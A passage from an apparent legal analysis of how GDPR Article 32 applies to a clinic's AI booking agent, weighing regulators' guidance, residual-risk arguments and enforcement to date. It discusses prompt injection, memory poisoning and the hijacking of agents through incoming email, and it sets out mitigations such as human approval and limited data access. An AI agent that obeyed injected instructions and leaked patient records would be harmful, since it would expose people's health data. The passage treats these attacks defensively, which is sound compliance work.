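A threat list is most useful for the first stage of the court's test, in which the controller identifies the risks. The ICO refers to a list of threats and mitigations for agents from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit. The clinic could record, for each threat on such a list, whether it applies and what the clinic has done about it. If the list included memory poisoning and the clinic had never considered it, an authority might reasonably ask why.

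NIST's revised guidance on incident response is relevant to restoring systems under point (c) of Article 32. The NCSC's David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixable. After reading this, the clinic could not easily argue that it had expected its filters to stop every attack. The AEPD refers readers to Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI as a model that organisations could adapt.

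Regulators can adopt industry recommendations quickly. Meta published its rule of two for agents in 2025, and by February 2026 the AEPD was presenting it as a minimum threshold. A clinic that had followed only data protection authorities would still have learned of it months late. Guidance can also become outdated. The AEPD's reference list includes a 2018 report on autonomous agents from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which predates agents built on today's language models. The report's general principles may still be sound, but it is not evidence of what protection against prompt injection was available in 2026.

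Following security guidance does not guarantee compliance with Article 32. Such guidance is often written to protect the organisation that uses it, while Article 32 protects the people whose data the organisation holds. Publishing a list of countermeasures does not prove that each one works, so the AEPD's demand for evidence applies to these measures too.

The clinic should keep a dated record of the measures it considered. For example, it might note in March that a design with a fixed plan would reduce the risk of hijacking, that its supplier does not offer one, and that it will ask again in September. If a breach occurred in June, an authority could disagree with the decision to wait, but the clinic could show that it had considered the question beforehand. Without the record, the clinic would have to argue after the breach that the safer design had been impractical, and the breach would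 make that argument less convincing.

### Whether the risk of hijacking can be acceptable

Even a well-tested combination of measures leaves some risk that an attacker will hijack the agent. It is an open legal question whether the clinic may accept that risk once it has reduced and documented it, or whether some data should not be connected to an agent at all.

Article 32 supports accepting some residual risk, because the CJEU has read it as a duty to manage the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it. Clinics may employ receptionists, who can also be tricked or send a letter to the wrong address. If any possibility of disclosure ruled out a technology, clinics could not use email.

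Parts of the AEPD's guidance support this view. The agency tells organisations to assume that failures will occur in complex processing and to design systems that limit the harm. It notes that people in Spain received an average of four personal data breach notices each in 2025. It also says that rejecting agents irrationally can be as harmful as accepting them uncritically, and that an agent may sometimes protect data better than manual work, for instance by using sensitive data without showing them to staff. The ICO observes that organisations cannot fully control an agent's behaviour but can decide whether to use it and how much risk to tolerate, which assumes that some risk is tolerable.

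However, documenting a risk does not automatically make it acceptable. A useful record would state what a hijacked agent could do, how many patients it could affect, what the tests found, who accepted the risk and when they will review it. A record that said only "We accept the risk of prompt injection" would give an authority almost no information. If the remaining risk is high, the clinic must consult the authority before it starts processing.

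The opposing view rests mainly on the burden of proof. The clinic has to show that its measures suit the risk, but it cannot say with much confidence how likely a hijacking is, because tests measure known attacks and attackers invent new ones. That uncertainty may be tolerable for data about opening hours, but with health data the harm can be severe and is irreversible. It also falls on patients who did not choose the agent and may gain little from it. The clinic could instead let patients move their appointments through an ordinary web form, without a language model.

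The Dutch authority leans toward this view when it advises keeping agents like OpenClaw off sensitive systems. So does the AEPD when it says that an email agent that breaks the rule of two "should not be allowed". In its rules for individuals, the AEPD similarly advises users who cannot limit an agent's access to what it needs to consider whether the task justifies connecting the whole service. The DPC's remark about health data gives weaker support, because it describes a risk without forbidding anything and appears in a statement about training.

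None of these positions bans connecting health data to agents. The Dutch warning, as MLex reports it, concerns agents that can act without prior approval, and the AEPD's example concerns a combination of properties. The AEPD can appear on both sides because it accepts that agents will sometimes fail but rejects designs in which a single failure could expose everything.

This approach also answers part of the argument about uncertainty. Suppose the clinic estimates a 5% chance each year of one successful hijacking, which with the original agent would expose the health data of all 200 patients. In the redesigned system, a hijacked drafting model could reach only one patient's record, and a receptionist would still have to approve the message. If the true chance were ten times higher, the original agent would have a 50% chance of exposing every patient within a year, while the redesigned one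 might expose one patient every two years, even if the receptionist caught nothing. Even if its estimate is badly wrong, the clinic can see that the original design is indefensible and can defend the redesigned one.

A strict reader could still object that the drafting model reads both a stranger's email and a patient's record. The clinic could meet much of this objection by keeping its most sensitive records, such as psychiatric notes, in a system the agent cannot reach. Booking an appointment does not require those notes.

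The two readings would conflict more sharply over an agent that summarises medical histories for a doctor, because it needs the sensitive data to do its job and the histories may include letters from outside the clinic. Under the first reading, a hospital could use the agent if it strictly limited where the summary can go, tested how often hidden text changes the summary, and had a doctor check the original documents. Under the second, the hospital would have to show that ordinary search software could not do the job well enough. The first reading fits the text of Article 32 better, since the article does not absolutely prohibit processing any type of data. But before a hospital relies on the first reading, it should have to prove, as the second suggests, that it needs the agent and that the worst outcome is limited.

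### Enforcement so far

No Article 32 decision or fine over the security of an AI agent appears to have become public by early December 2026, so no authority has yet had to choose between these readings in a published case.

Authorities have acted on other uses of AI. In *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), the AEPD announced on 23 September that it had warned a company about a CV-screening tool. On 6 October the AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two municipalities about video surveillance projects with AI functions. The agency did not present either as a case about agents, but both concerned systems that the organisations were still planning or considering. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority warn a controller that intended processing is likely to infringe the law, so the clinic could receive a warning before any breach occurred.

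In the Spanish breach notification from September, the agent belonged to the attacker, so the case is not a precedent for hijacked agents either. Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado*, reports the agency's view that AI creates no new threats but makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable. An authority that takes this view will probably look first at familiar measures, such as access controls and monitoring, even when an attack involves an agent.

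Ireland's regulator, the DPC, has so far relied on negotiation. It obtained the commitments in its December statement through discussions with the companies, although it says it will take further regulatory action where necessary. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the DPC expects more cases involving agents. If the DPC settles these in the same way, the clinic may benefit from safer products without learning what Article 32 requires of its own set-up.

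The lack of published decisions is weak evidence that agents are secure or that organisations are complying. Investigations take time, and a clinic may not notice that an attacker has hijacked its agent. If the clinic reports the breach, the authority may record it as an email sent to the wrong person, without mentioning that an agent sent it.
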